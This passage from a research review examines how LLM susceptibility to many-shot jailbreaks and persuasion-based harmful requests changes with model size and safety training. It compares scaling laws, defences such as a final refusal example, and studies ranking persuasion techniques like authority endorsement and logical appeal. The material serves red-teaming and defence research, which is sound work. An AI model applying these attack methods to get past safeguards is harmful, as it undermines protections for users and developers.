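*ρ*<sub>H</sub>*P*<sub>H</sub><sup>*n*</sup> / (*ρ*<sub>H</sub>*P*<sub>H</sub><sup>*n*</sup> + *ρ*<sub>S</sub>*P*<sub>S</sub><sup>*n*</sup>)

To predict the next answer, the model averages over the two behaviours, weighting each by its updated probability. The probability of another harmful answer is therefore

(*ρ*<sub>H</sub>*P*<sub>H</sub><sup>*n*+1</sup> + *ρ*<sub>S</sub>*P*<sub>S</sub><sup>*n*+1</sup>) / (*ρ*<sub>H</sub>*P*<sub>H</sub><sup>*n*</sup> + *ρ*<sub>S</sub>*P*<sub>S</sub><sup>*n*</sup>)

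This is the Bayesian law for two behaviours. It is easier to follow as odds, the probability of the harmful behaviour divided by that of the safe one:

odds after *n* examples = (*ρ*<sub>H</sub>/*ρ*<sub>S</sub>) × (*P*<sub>H</sub>/*P*<sub>S</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>

Every example multiplies the odds of the harmful behaviour by the same factor. Suppose that factor is 2 and the prior odds are 1 to 1,000. Ten examples multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes the harmful behaviour slightly more likely than the safe one. If safety training had lowered the prior odds a thousandfold, to 1 to 1,000,000, the attacker would need 20 examples, only ten more.

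Real examples differ in length and in how informative they are, so Arora and colleagues multiply *n* by a fitted constant for the efficiency of learning. In the resulting law, the prior is how inclined the model is towards a behaviour before it sees any examples, and the efficiency is how much each example counts. *P*<sub>H</sub> reflects how well the model knows the harmful behaviour, and the probability of a harmful answer approaches this value in a very long prompt. Training that lowers only the prior delays the attack, while training that removes the knowledge would limit it at any prompt length.

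Anil and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical result by Wolf and others that points to the same conclusion. It states that if a model reasons about its prompt in a Bayesian way, a long enough prompt can draw out any behaviour the model is capable of. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) applies this approach to attacks on models that accept images as well as text.

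### How much delay a lower starting point buys

When safety training makes a harmful answer less likely at the start, it multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs under the power law, but only adds to that number under the Bayesian law. With *K* at 0, raising *C* from 10 to 20 makes a harmful answer about 22,000 times less likely after one example. If the exponent is 0.5, an attacker who wants a negative log-likelihood of 1 then needs 400 examples instead of 100. If each example doubled the odds, as in the Bayesian illustration, the attacker would need only about 14 more examples to make up for the same drop in probability.

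Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, connect the two laws by letting each further example count for less than the one before. In their model, the logarithm of the odds after *N* examples is

*b* + *γN*<sup>1−*d*</sup>

where *b* is the logarithm of the prior odds, *γ* is the weight of the first example, and *d*, between 0 and 1, is how quickly later examples lose value. The harmful behaviour becomes the likelier one when this sum passes zero, at

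*N* = (−*b*/*γ*)<sup>1/(1−*d*)</sup>

When *d* is 0, every example counts fully, and the attacker needs 10 examples to overcome prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and 20 to overcome 1 to 1,000,000, as in the illustration. When *d* is 0.5 and the first example still doubles the odds, the attacker needs about 99 and 397 examples respectively. The number of examples needed quadruples between the two cases, as in the power law with an exponent of 0.5. The protection that a given amount of safety training provides therefore depends heavily on how fast examples lose their value.

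Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on yes-or-no personality questions with up to 128 examples, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They also "steered" the models towards or away from a trait by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the models' internal activity. Within a moderate range, steering shifted the logarithm of the odds by about the same amount regardless of the number of examples, as if it had changed only *b*. The formula's predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.97 to 0.98. The researchers tested these predictions on steering strengths left out of the fit, not on longer prompts, so the correlations are poor evidence about behaviour beyond 128 examples.

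In the same test, Llama 3.1 70B began to show the unwanted traits after only a few examples, while smaller models often needed more. This agrees with the Claude 2.0 result that larger models need fewer examples. But the comparison doesn't distinguish faster learning from weaker initial resistance, and the test used only yes-or-no questions.

### Toy models and Llama 3.1, before and after training

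Arora and colleagues first tried their law on small models they had trained from scratch. The training text came in equal amounts from five artificial random processes, so the correct prior was known, and the priors they inferred with the law were roughly equal, as expected. They then trained each model further on text from only one process, as a stand-in for safety training, and used examples in the prompt to try to bring back the other four.

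Small amounts of this extra training changed the prior much more than they changed the model's knowledge of each process. Past a certain amount, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured process, and larger models needed more training before this happened. The models' knowledge of the processes changed after about the same amount of training at every size. If assistants behave similarly, a developer who gives every model the same amount of safety training will leave the larger ones easier to return to their earlier behaviour. When the experiment gave models equal numbers of training steps instead of equal computation, the small models were undertrained and the effect of size looked bigger than it was.

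The training method also mattered. Another experiment used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. This reduced the models' knowledge of all five processes, including the favoured one, and every formula fitted the resulting curves less well. Safety training can therefore change more than the prior, although damaging wanted behaviour is a poor way to achieve this.

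The table compares the Bayesian law with three alternatives. The bounded power law is Anil's version of the power law that also works for a prompt with no examples, and the logistic law is a similar S-shaped curve. Each figure is the average error as a share of the average probability.

| Formula | Toy models, whole curve | Toy models, forecast from the first 5% of the curve | Models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, whole curve |
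|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.74% | 6.21% | 16.75% |
| Bounded power law | 2.72% | 11.38% | 16.37% |
| Logistic law | 2.68% | 8.14% | 15.99% |
| Bayesian law | 2.79% | 4.93% | 16.28% |

The Bayesian law was best at forecasting the rest of a curve from its beginning, which is what a developer would want from it. But it was best only with a simplification that makes several of its probabilities equal. Without that simplification, its forecasting error was 18.20%, higher than that of any formula in the table.

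The last column covers seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families. The tests were two sets of reasoning questions, three sets of personality questions and a set of harmful requests. The Bayesian law's error ranged from 6.9% for Llama 3.1 8B to 29.0% for Gemma 2B, and was 8.9% for the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B. Only the logistic law differed significantly from the Bayesian law, and it fitted slightly better. Arora and colleagues therefore conclude that the models' behaviour is compatible with a Bayesian interpretation, but they don't claim to have shown that the models are Bayesian learners.

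Their most direct evidence on training comes from comparing two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained only to predict text and one that had also gone through Meta's later training. The later training lowered the prior for the harmful requests and for all three unwanted personality traits. With enough examples, though, the fitted probability that the model had adopted the unwanted behaviour approached its maximum in both versions. The researchers take this as further evidence that the training changed the model's inclination but not its knowledge. They suggest that developers may use too little computation for later training, relative to the initial stage, to change more than the inclination.

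This agrees with what Anil and colleagues saw in Claude, but it is one comparison at one model size. Meta's later training also taught the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so not every difference between the versions is due to safety training. The inferred prior is less certain for harmful requests than for personality questions because these formulas fit them much less well.

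### Flipped labels

Experiments with flipped labels raise the same issue without any harmful content. A model that has learned what "positive" and "negative" mean has a strong prior, and swapped labels are evidence against it. Wei and colleagues put 32 examples in each prompt and gradually increased the share with wrong labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 ended at 22.5%, fairly close to the 9.7% it would have scored by following the swapped labels perfectly. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. All four GPT-3 models, including one with an estimated 175 billion parameters, fell only to about the level of guessing. Within the PaLM family, larger models followed the flipped labels more, but the GPT-3 results show that size alone was not enough.

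Wei and colleagues also tested Flan-PaLM, a version of the PaLM models that Google had trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. No Flan-PaLM model scored below random guessing, even when every label in the prompt was wrong. The training also helped the models learn from examples whose labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". With those labels, Flan-PaLM 8B scored 9.6 percentage points higher than PaLM 8B and nearly matched PaLM 62B. The training made the models better at learning from examples but also made them rely more on what they already knew, so a model that resists misleading examples may still be able to learn from examples.

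Further training can also reverse that resistance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) trained models on tasks whose labels were arbitrary symbols, so they had to work out each label's meaning from the examples. At every size, these models followed flipped labels much better than models with ordinary instruction training, though the new training included no flipped labels. Instruction training had apparently suppressed the ability without removing it.

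More recent small models respond to flipped labels too. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with up to eight examples. On a set of film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.5% with eight correctly labelled examples and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot override the meaning of a label. The paper's main measure counts only answers that match both the correct label and its flipped replacement, so it is zero for any model. Accuracy is more informative. On sentiment tasks, one flipped example lowered Llama's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the effect was still growing when the test ended.

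A model of this size can learn flipped labels when given more examples. In a similar test on financial news with up to 128 examples, Bigelow and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B did so, though it needed many more examples than for the personality questions. The small models that seemed unable to override their knowledge in 2023 might also have needed more examples or better training. The tests at the time could not show whether this was the reason or whether the models were too small.

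### Training that flattened the curve

The main challenge to the 2024 result comes from Ackerman and Panickssery, the latter of whom had also worked on the Claude experiments. In 2025 they trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a refusal or a polite answer, and half of these used made-up labels instead of the usual user and assistant markers. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles, included to preserve useful learning from examples.

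The table shows how the curves changed for attacks with made-up labels. A negative slope means extra examples make the unwanted answer more likely, and a positive slope means they make it less likely.

| Test | Slope before training | Slope after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | −0.022 | −0.013 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | −0.003 | 0.003 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | −0.007 | 0.001 |
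| Insults | −0.013 | 0.005 |

Three of the four slopes reached zero or went slightly past it. The training data had included only the first set of harmful questions and the insults, so the effect carried over to new sources of harmful questions. Other language models judged the replies to the longest attacks and found almost no harmful ones after the training. On the first set, the training seems to have slowed the learning without stopping it, since the slope stayed negative. The researchers estimate that attacks on this set with the standard markers would begin to work again at around 256 examples.

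The trained model kept its general ability to learn from examples. It did as well as before on a puzzle that it could only solve by working out a rule from the prompt, and it refused fewer harmless requests. These results suggest that a defence need not damage useful learning, as Anil and colleagues had worried it might. However, the puzzle was a single task, and the training data had included related ones. The model's style also became slightly worse, with judges more often preferring the original model's replies in long ordinary conversations.

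Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where the earlier training had failed because they included attacks with made-up labels. The length of the training attacks may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to 10 examples and tested with up to 30, so they were measuring how well the defence extended to longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks of up to 49 harmful answers or 65 insults and tested with at most 48. Their curves are flat over lengths covered in training, but the experiment does not show whether they would stay flat at several hundred examples. The researchers suggest that if they didn't, training on longer attacks might be enough to fix it.

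The study covers one model with 8 billion parameters, so it cannot show how the defence varies with size. It suggests that the model may have resisted attacks with made-up labels partly because the model could not work out what the labels meant. A larger model probably could, in which case removing the standard markers would protect it less and the additional training would matter more.

Steering the model's internal activity also did little to build resistance. Weak steering had no effect on the attack, while strong steering disrupted both the attack and ordinary learning from the prompt.

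Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that targeted measures neutralised many-shot attacks of up to 256 examples. Kim and colleagues later found that the attack rarely worked on Llama 3.1 70B with 256 examples, which fits Meta's report, but usually worked with 512. The measures may only have increased the number of examples the attack needs, although the full context window could also explain the result at 512.

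Results for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B conflict. It complied with none of Kim's requests in the ordinary setting, even at 512 examples. But *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 63.5% attack success rate on the same model with far fewer examples (32 in one part of the paper and 64 in another). The two studies used different requests and judges. A developer's report that a model withstands attacks of a given length may therefore not hold for another attacker's examples.

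Chen and colleagues also tested two recent methods that train a model on attacks spread over several turns of conversation. These lowered the 63.5% to 28.0% and 25.0%. The more effective one also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused, from 9.0% to 28.0% on one test. The study gives these results for only one prompt length, so they don't show whether the training lowered the exponent or only the starting point.

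### Defences in the prompt

A company can also defend a model without retraining it, by adding text to the prompt. Anil and colleagues tested two such defences against attacks with 205 examples of deception, which succeeded 61% of the time without a defence. Placing examples of refusals at the start of the prompt lowered the success rate only to 54%, while placing a written warning both before and after the attack lowered it to 2%. The researchers did not measure how the warnings would affect ordinary use.

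Chen and colleagues' results suggest that position may explain much of the difference. They added one fixed example of a refusal to attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and varied its position.

| Position of the refusal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| End, after the harmful request | 4.2% |

The simple Bayesian law cannot account for this pattern. It multiplies the probabilities of all the examples, and the product is the same in any order, so one refusal should have the same effect wherever it appears. But a refusal at the end of the prompt cut the average odds of success by a factor of about 40, while one at the start cut them by a factor of only about 1.3. The law may still describe the average effect of a long run of similar examples, but it leaves out the extra influence of whatever comes just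 before the reply.

Chen and colleagues explain many-shot attacks differently, as temporary training that happens while the model reads the prompt. In two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, they tracked how the internal activity produced by a single harmful request changed as they added examples. With one example, the activity resembled that for other harmful requests. By 16 examples, it had gradually moved towards the activity for harmless ones, as if the model no longer recognised the request as harmful. Their mathematical argument approximates the examples' combined effect as a sum, so on its own it gives no reason to expect the order of the examples to matter either. They propose that a refusal has an unusually strong effect because safety training has taught the model to treat many kinds of harmful request in the same way.

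With the refusal at the end of the prompt, the success rate stayed at or below 4.2% on four models as the attack grew from 32 to 256 examples. Without it, the attack generally worked better as it grew longer, and at 256 examples it succeeded 10.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3, two of the more resistant models. The defence hardly changed the models' scores on ordinary tasks or how often they refused harmless requests. Among the methods tested so far, it comes closest to a defence that does not weaken with prompt length, although the probability of harm can rise while the success rate stays flat near zero. Chen and colleagues tested the defence only against existing attacks, none of which was designed to get around it.

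## Persuasively worded requests for harmful help

Many-shot attacks need a long prompt with many examples, but persuasion may take only a sentence or two, and most people already know how to give a plausible reason, mention an expert or appeal to sympathy. Larger models might be easier to persuade because they are better at understanding such appeals, but they might also see more clearly what a request is for. A well-known 2024 study suggested that stronger models may be more vulnerable, though its results barely support this, and a much larger study in 2025 found the opposite.

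### Forty persuasion techniques

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) compiled 40 persuasion techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. They report grouping these into 13 strategies, although their table has 15 headings. The table below gives some examples.

| Strategy | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Information | Evidence, logical appeal |
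| Credibility | Expert endorsement, authority endorsement, testimonial from a non-expert |
| Norms | Social proof (other people do it) |
| Commitment | Foot-in-the-door (a small request first), door-in-the-face (a large request first) |
| Emotion | Positive or negative emotional appeal, storytelling |
| Scarcity | Limited supply, time pressure |
| Threat | Threats |
| Deception | False promises, misrepresentation, false information |

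The researchers trained a version of GPT-3.5 to reword harmful requests using a named persuasion technique. They first tested the reworded requests on the standard GPT-3.5 of June 2023. They used 42 original requests, three for each of 14 categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. Each request had 20 versions per technique, for a total of 33,600 prompts. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success.

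GPT-3.5 refused the plain requests but complied with some persuasive versions in every category. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats were among the least effective. Authority endorsement here means citing an authority to support a request for help, not a false expert endorsing a wrong answer. The best technique depended on the subject. Logical appeal worked well for unauthorised legal advice and less well for political campaigning, while negative emotional appeals worked well for political campaigning and less well for legal advice.

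The ranking of persuasion techniques by effectiveness also varies by model. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam, 2025) tested seven principles of persuasion on six open models. Appeals to authority were the most effective on Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi-4 but the least effective on Llama 3.

Their results also don't separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of extra tries, so we can't tell how much the persuasion added. On Llama 3, success rose from 20.0% for plain requests to 45.8% for persuasive ones, but each plain request had one try and each persuasive request had seven, one per principle. Seven independent tries at 20.0% would succeed at least once 79% of the time. Repeated tries at one request are not really independent, since a model may refuse some requests every time, so we would need a test of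 seven plain tries to measure what persuasion added.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The claim about stronger models comes from a second experiment, in which Zeng and colleagues tested five models on 50 other harmful requests. They retrained their rewording model on 230 prompts that had already worked on GPT-3.5, then tried the 40 techniques in turn on each request until one succeeded. A "trial" was one pass through all 40 techniques, so each request got up to 120 attempts in three trials and up to 400 in ten.

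| Target | Success within 3 trials | Success within 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% |

The attack was tested on 50 requests, so each one changes the success rate by two percentage points. After three trials, the attack had worked on 44 requests with GPT-4 and 43 with GPT-3.5. After ten trials, it had worked on 46 with GPT-4 and 47 with GPT-3.5. The researchers report that it also worked on more requests with GPT-4 after one trial, but they give the one-trial rates only on a graph. An early difference would be more informative than a late one, because the rates have more room to differ before they near 100%. But with so few requests, the margin of error on each rate is roughly ten points either way.

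The set-up may also have skewed the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The rewording model had learned from prompts that worked on GPT-3.5, which should have made GPT-3.5 the easier target. But the scoring probably raised the success rate against GPT-4, because only a fully harmful answer counted as a success and a more capable model tends to write more complete answers. GPT-4 also judged its own replies.

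Zeng and colleagues suggest that in model families susceptible to persuasion, models understand persuasion better as they become more capable and helpful, and so respond to it more.

Tests of defences support the idea a little better. One defence, which splits the words of a prompt into unusual pieces before the model reads it, lowered the ten-trial success rate to 24% for Llama 2 7B, 62% for GPT-3.5 and 76% for GPT-4. Of the seven defences tested, four helped GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5, two helped both equally and one helped GPT-4 slightly more. GPT-4 was probably harder to protect because it could still make sense of the altered text. Better comprehension can therefore make an attack harder to disrupt, but this doesn't show that it makes a model easier to persuade.

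Even a large gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have shown little about the effect of size, because OpenAI has not published either model's parameter count and the two also differ in training. For example, extra safety training in GPT-4 could have hidden an increase in susceptibility due to size.

Susceptibility can vary greatly between developers. The same attack had a 0% success rate within three trials on both Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the gap between these Anthropic models and OpenAI's was far larger than the two points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues think the reason may be Anthropic's use of feedback from AI systems in training, though they did not test this.

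Claude resisted persuasion, but many-shot attacks with enough examples often worked on Claude 2.0. Although the requests and scoring differed between the persuasion and many-shot tests, the contrast suggests that resistance to persuasion is a poor predictor of resistance to repeated examples.

### The gap between attacker and target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. The attackers used four methods, including a version of Zeng's, against 29 targets. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers first removed the safety training from 22 open models so that these would not refuse to act as attackers. They gave all the targets the same safety instructions, originally written for Llama 2.

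The measure of capability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Models with higher scores succeeded more often as attackers and were generally harder to attack as targets. Attack success was most closely related to the attacker's scores in social-science subjects such as psychology, and those scores may reflect skill at persuasion.

To put both trends into one formula, Panfilov and colleagues converted the scores to logits. The logit of a proportion *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It is 0 when *p* is 50%, and it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. If *d* is the attacker's score in logits minus the target's, the median trend was

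logit(success) = 1.73*d* − 0.79

An attacker with a score of 0.62, about the highest in the study, has a logit of 0.49. A target with a score of 0.40 has a logit of −0.41, so *d* is 0.90. The formula gives 1.73 × 0.90 − 0.79, or about 0.76, which converts to a success rate of 68%. The table shows the same calculation for stronger targets.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Gap *d* | Logit of success | Predicted success |
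|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 68% |
| 0.62 | 0 | −0.79 | 31% |
| 0.85 | −1.25 | −2.94 | 5% |

An attacker as capable as its target succeeds 31% of the time. An attacker would need a score of about 0.72 to succeed half the time against the target that scores 0.62.

The formula predicts that an attacker that does not change will succeed less and less often against newer models. Panfilov and colleagues expect this to happen to human testers, whom they treat as having a score of 0.898. But an attacker can switch to a better model, so a more capable target is safer only if attackers improve more slowly than it does. If the attacker in the example also improved to 0.85, its success rate against the strongest target would return to 31%.

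The researchers fitted a separate line for each target, using the results of all its attackers. Only the attacker's score varied within each fit, so the slope of 1.73 measures how much a better attacker helps. The formula above assumes that a better target hurts the attacker by the same amount.

Two other results make this assumption more plausible. When the researchers compared targets directly, leaving out four unusual models, capability accounted for 83% of the variation in the highest success rate against each target. A curve fitted only to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models also came close to predicting the results for newer Google and OpenAI models.

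The study also doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion. For each pair of models, the researchers kept only the success rate of the most successful attack. Zeng's method did relatively well against the most resistant targets but was weaker overall than two other methods, which let an attacking model revise its prompts after each failure. Those two methods can use emotional appeals, role-play and other tricks. The finding that more capable models are harder to talk into giving harmful help therefore applies to a mixture of methods rather than to persuasion alone.

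### The early Llama models

The four models that Panfilov and colleagues left out were Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B. All were much harder to attack than their test scores predicted. Llama 2 is known for refusing even harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have had training against attacks. Later Llama models fit the general trend again.

An exam score measures a model's knowledge and reasoning, but these four models show that resistance also depends on how the developer trained the model. The amount of computation spent on safety training might be a more direct measure, though developers rarely disclose it. Without that figure, the link between capability and resistance is hard to interpret. Newer models tend to have both higher scores and better safety training, so the training could explain much of the trend.

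Leaving out four of 29 models is reasonable for describing the others, but it means the formula applies to a new model only if its developer has not made an unusual effort on safety, and outsiders may not know whether it has.

Even Llama 2's resistance depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In Zeng's experiment, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68% of requests within 120 attempts and to 92% within 400. Panfilov and colleagues stopped at 25 attempts, gave the model extra safety instructions, and used different requests and a different judge, so their result doesn't necessarily conflict with Zeng's.

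Comparing models of different sizes within one family would remove some of the differences in training. Panfilov and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 models followed a consistent curve, which implies that a given attacker succeeds less often against the larger ones.

### GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o

The best-known experiment on persuading models, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), tested only one model in full, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The researchers asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic. Half the prompts used one of seven principles of persuasion popularised by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the paper: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity (a sense of shared identity). The other half were controls of similar length and tone, in which, for example, someone with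 no knowledge of AI replaced a famous AI developer.

Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. But compliance with the lidocaine request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across the seven control prompts, none of which was meant to be persuasive. Incidental wording can evidently matter as much as persuasion, so the effect of a principle depends heavily on how researchers word its prompt. Meincke and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the principles.

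They also ran a pilot study on GPT-4o, which they describe as larger. It covered the original two requests and five similar ones, making 49 combinations of request and principle. In 12 of these, GPT-4o complied every time even without persuasion. In another ten, it never complied, with or without persuasion. The researchers excluded these 22 combinations. In the other 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. The table gives separate averages for insults and drug requests, calculated from the paper's regression results.

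| Model and requests | Insults: control | Insults: persuasion | Drugs: control | Drugs: persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, two original requests | 28.1% | 67.4% | 38.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, five further requests | 13.3% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o, seven requests, 22 cases removed | 1.1% | 15.7% | 67.3% | 69.0% |

Persuasion increased compliance much less in GPT-4o. Assuming persuasion made no difference in the cases where GPT-4o always complied, compliance rose by an average of about 6 percentage points over all 49 combinations, compared with 28 to 39 for GPT-4o mini.

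GPT-4o often answered drug requests without any persuasion, which left less room for persuasion to raise its compliance, so the smaller rise does not make it the safer model for these requests. Requests for insults are the better test, because GPT-4o almost always refused them in the control prompts. Its compliance with these rose about half as much as GPT-4o mini's in percentage points, or less, but persuasion multiplied the odds of compliance by about 17 for GPT-4o and about 5 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o's figure is inflated because it excludes the cases where the model never complied, so this is weak evidence that the larger model is easier to persuade. The results do show that a smaller rise in percentage points can come from a lower starting rate.

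As with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this comparison is between two models from one developer that were probably trained differently. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) also found the opposite ranking on another task, with GPT-4o more susceptible than the other model when grading answers that contained persuasive language.

### When models recognise persuasion

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, May 2026) is a stricter version of the same team's earlier experiment. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason in writing before they answer. In 126,000 conversations about six regulated substances, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

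The 16-point rise was less than half the rise in 2025, and the researchers conclude that reasoning models are more resistant. That may well be true, but the team also used different requests and prompts, and it scored partial help separately from full help. It chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so the control rate partly reflects that choice.

The new prompts probably make the newer models look more persuadable than the old prompts would have. Two of the researchers told Dolan (2026), in an interview for *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that compliance fell sharply when newer models detected a persuasion tactic, so the team had to make its cues less obvious. Some models identified the tactic in their written reasoning.

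This is a problem for Zeng's explanation. Understanding persuasion better may help a model follow an appeal, but it may also help the model recognise attempts to manipulate it. Which effect is stronger could depend on how subtle the appeal is and how the developer has trained the model to respond when it notices one. The 2026 experiment can't show how the balance between these effects varies with model size, because all three models are among their developers' smaller ones.

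*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) does compare larger and smaller models, but it covers only one technique. Jordan first made a large request that the model was expected to refuse, then a smaller version of it. Zeng and colleagues include this technique in their list, but they used it in a single message, with no real refusal. Jordan tested nine models on 60 requests for a critical opinion about real institutions, such as which member of a group deserved some criticism. The table shows the percentage-point change in compliance with the smaller request when the large one came first.

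| Developer | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: +25.8 | Claude Haiku 4.5: −16.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 sol: −15.5 | GPT-5 mini: +5.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: −23.0 | Gemini 3 Flash: −2.2 |

The technique increased compliance in Anthropic's larger model and reduced it in the smaller one. At OpenAI and Google, it reduced compliance in the larger models and had no statistically significant effect on the smaller ones. A study of only one developer's models could have found a clear effect of size in either direction, depending on the developer. Jordan concludes that the result depends on model family, not scale. The strongest effect was on Claude Opus 5, whose compliance rose from 29.3% to 65.8%, so the resistance to persuasion seen in early Anthropic models does not extend to every later model and technique.

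Asking a harmless question first, instead of the large request, lowered compliance in all nine models. If Jordan had used the harmless question as the baseline, the technique would have looked more effective than it was.

These were requests for mild opinions. Jordan also tried the technique on requests that six of the models had sometimes refused in public safety tests. Most of those requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points.

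### Fluency and persuasion in Indian languages

Comparing one model across languages also tests whether persuasion works because the model understands it, since the model's fluency changes while its size and weights stay the same. In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) reworded 300 harmful requests using six of Zeng's techniques and translated them from English into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. They tested five open models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the replies from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success.

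Authority endorsement and logical appeal did best on average in the Indian languages, as they had on GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 72.3% in Hindi, 66.5% in Marathi, 66.4% in Bengali, 66.2% in English and 58.6% in Punjabi. Mondal and colleagues argue that models are more susceptible in languages they know well, and that a low rate may reflect poor fluency more than good safety training.

The averages support this only in part. Models of this kind are usually most fluent in English, yet English came fourth. Hindi's lead depends on one model, Llama-3-Nanda-10B, which its developers trained mainly on Hindi and English. The average for the other four models is highest in Bengali, at 76%, followed by Marathi at 74% and Hindi at 73%. Punjabi is still clearly the lowest, at 67%.

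The kinds of reply help explain the difference between Hindi and Punjabi. The table leaves out replies that gave only hints.

| Model and language | Harmful answer | Partial answer | Explicit refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Hindi | 71.6% | 8.2% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Punjabi | 65.1% | 24.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3-Nanda-10B, Hindi | 68.3% | 9.1% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3-Nanda-10B, Punjabi | 23.2% | 6.9% | 55.0% |

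Llama 3.1 8B refused less often in Punjabi than in Hindi, but it gave many more partial answers. The requests succeeded slightly less often in Punjabi, seemingly because the answers were weaker, as Mondal and colleagues suggest. Nanda explicitly refused more than half of the Punjabi requests, so weak answers cannot explain most of the low success rate there. Perhaps persuasion worked only where Nanda understood it well, which would fit Zeng's explanation, or perhaps the additional training in Hindi weakened its refusals in that language. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

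In another test, Mondal and colleagues told a model to answer Punjabi prompts in English. The attack's success rate on requests about illegal activity rose from 68.9% to 82.2%. The persuasive text was still in Punjabi, so the model presumably understood it no better. The success rate seems to have risen because the model wrote better answers in English, not because the persuasion became more convincing. However, the test probably used only about 180 prompts, judging by the percentages, and the instruction to use English could itself have affected refusals.

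The success rate for persuasive prompts includes requests that would have worked without persuasion. Across the Indian languages, persuasion raised the success rate by 39.1 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 31.6 for Gemma 3 4B and only 11.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, which already complied with many of the plain requests. Llama's high overall rate is therefore due more to weak refusals in these languages than to unusual susceptibility to persuasion.

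Mondal and colleagues also tested the larger Llama 3.3 70B on requests about physical harm. It gave harmful answers 46.8% of the time across the four Indian languages, which they cite as evidence that the weakness persists in larger models. But the five smaller models averaged about 72% on the same requests. Llama 3.3 is a later release with different training, so the gap can't be attributed to size alone. Still, the larger model's lower rate is the opposite of what would be expected if fluency were the main cause of susceptibility.

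## Misleading cues and user opinions: where larger models did worse

A prompt can mislead a model without any attempt at persuasion, for example by including a wrong hint, a stray instruction, unrepresentative examples or the user's opinion. In 2022 and 2023, researchers collected such tests on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Those results are still a common reason for expecting susceptibility to rise with size. But many of the trends reversed in still larger models, and in some of the tests the larger models went wrong because the prompt influenced them too little.

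### The Inverse Scaling Prize

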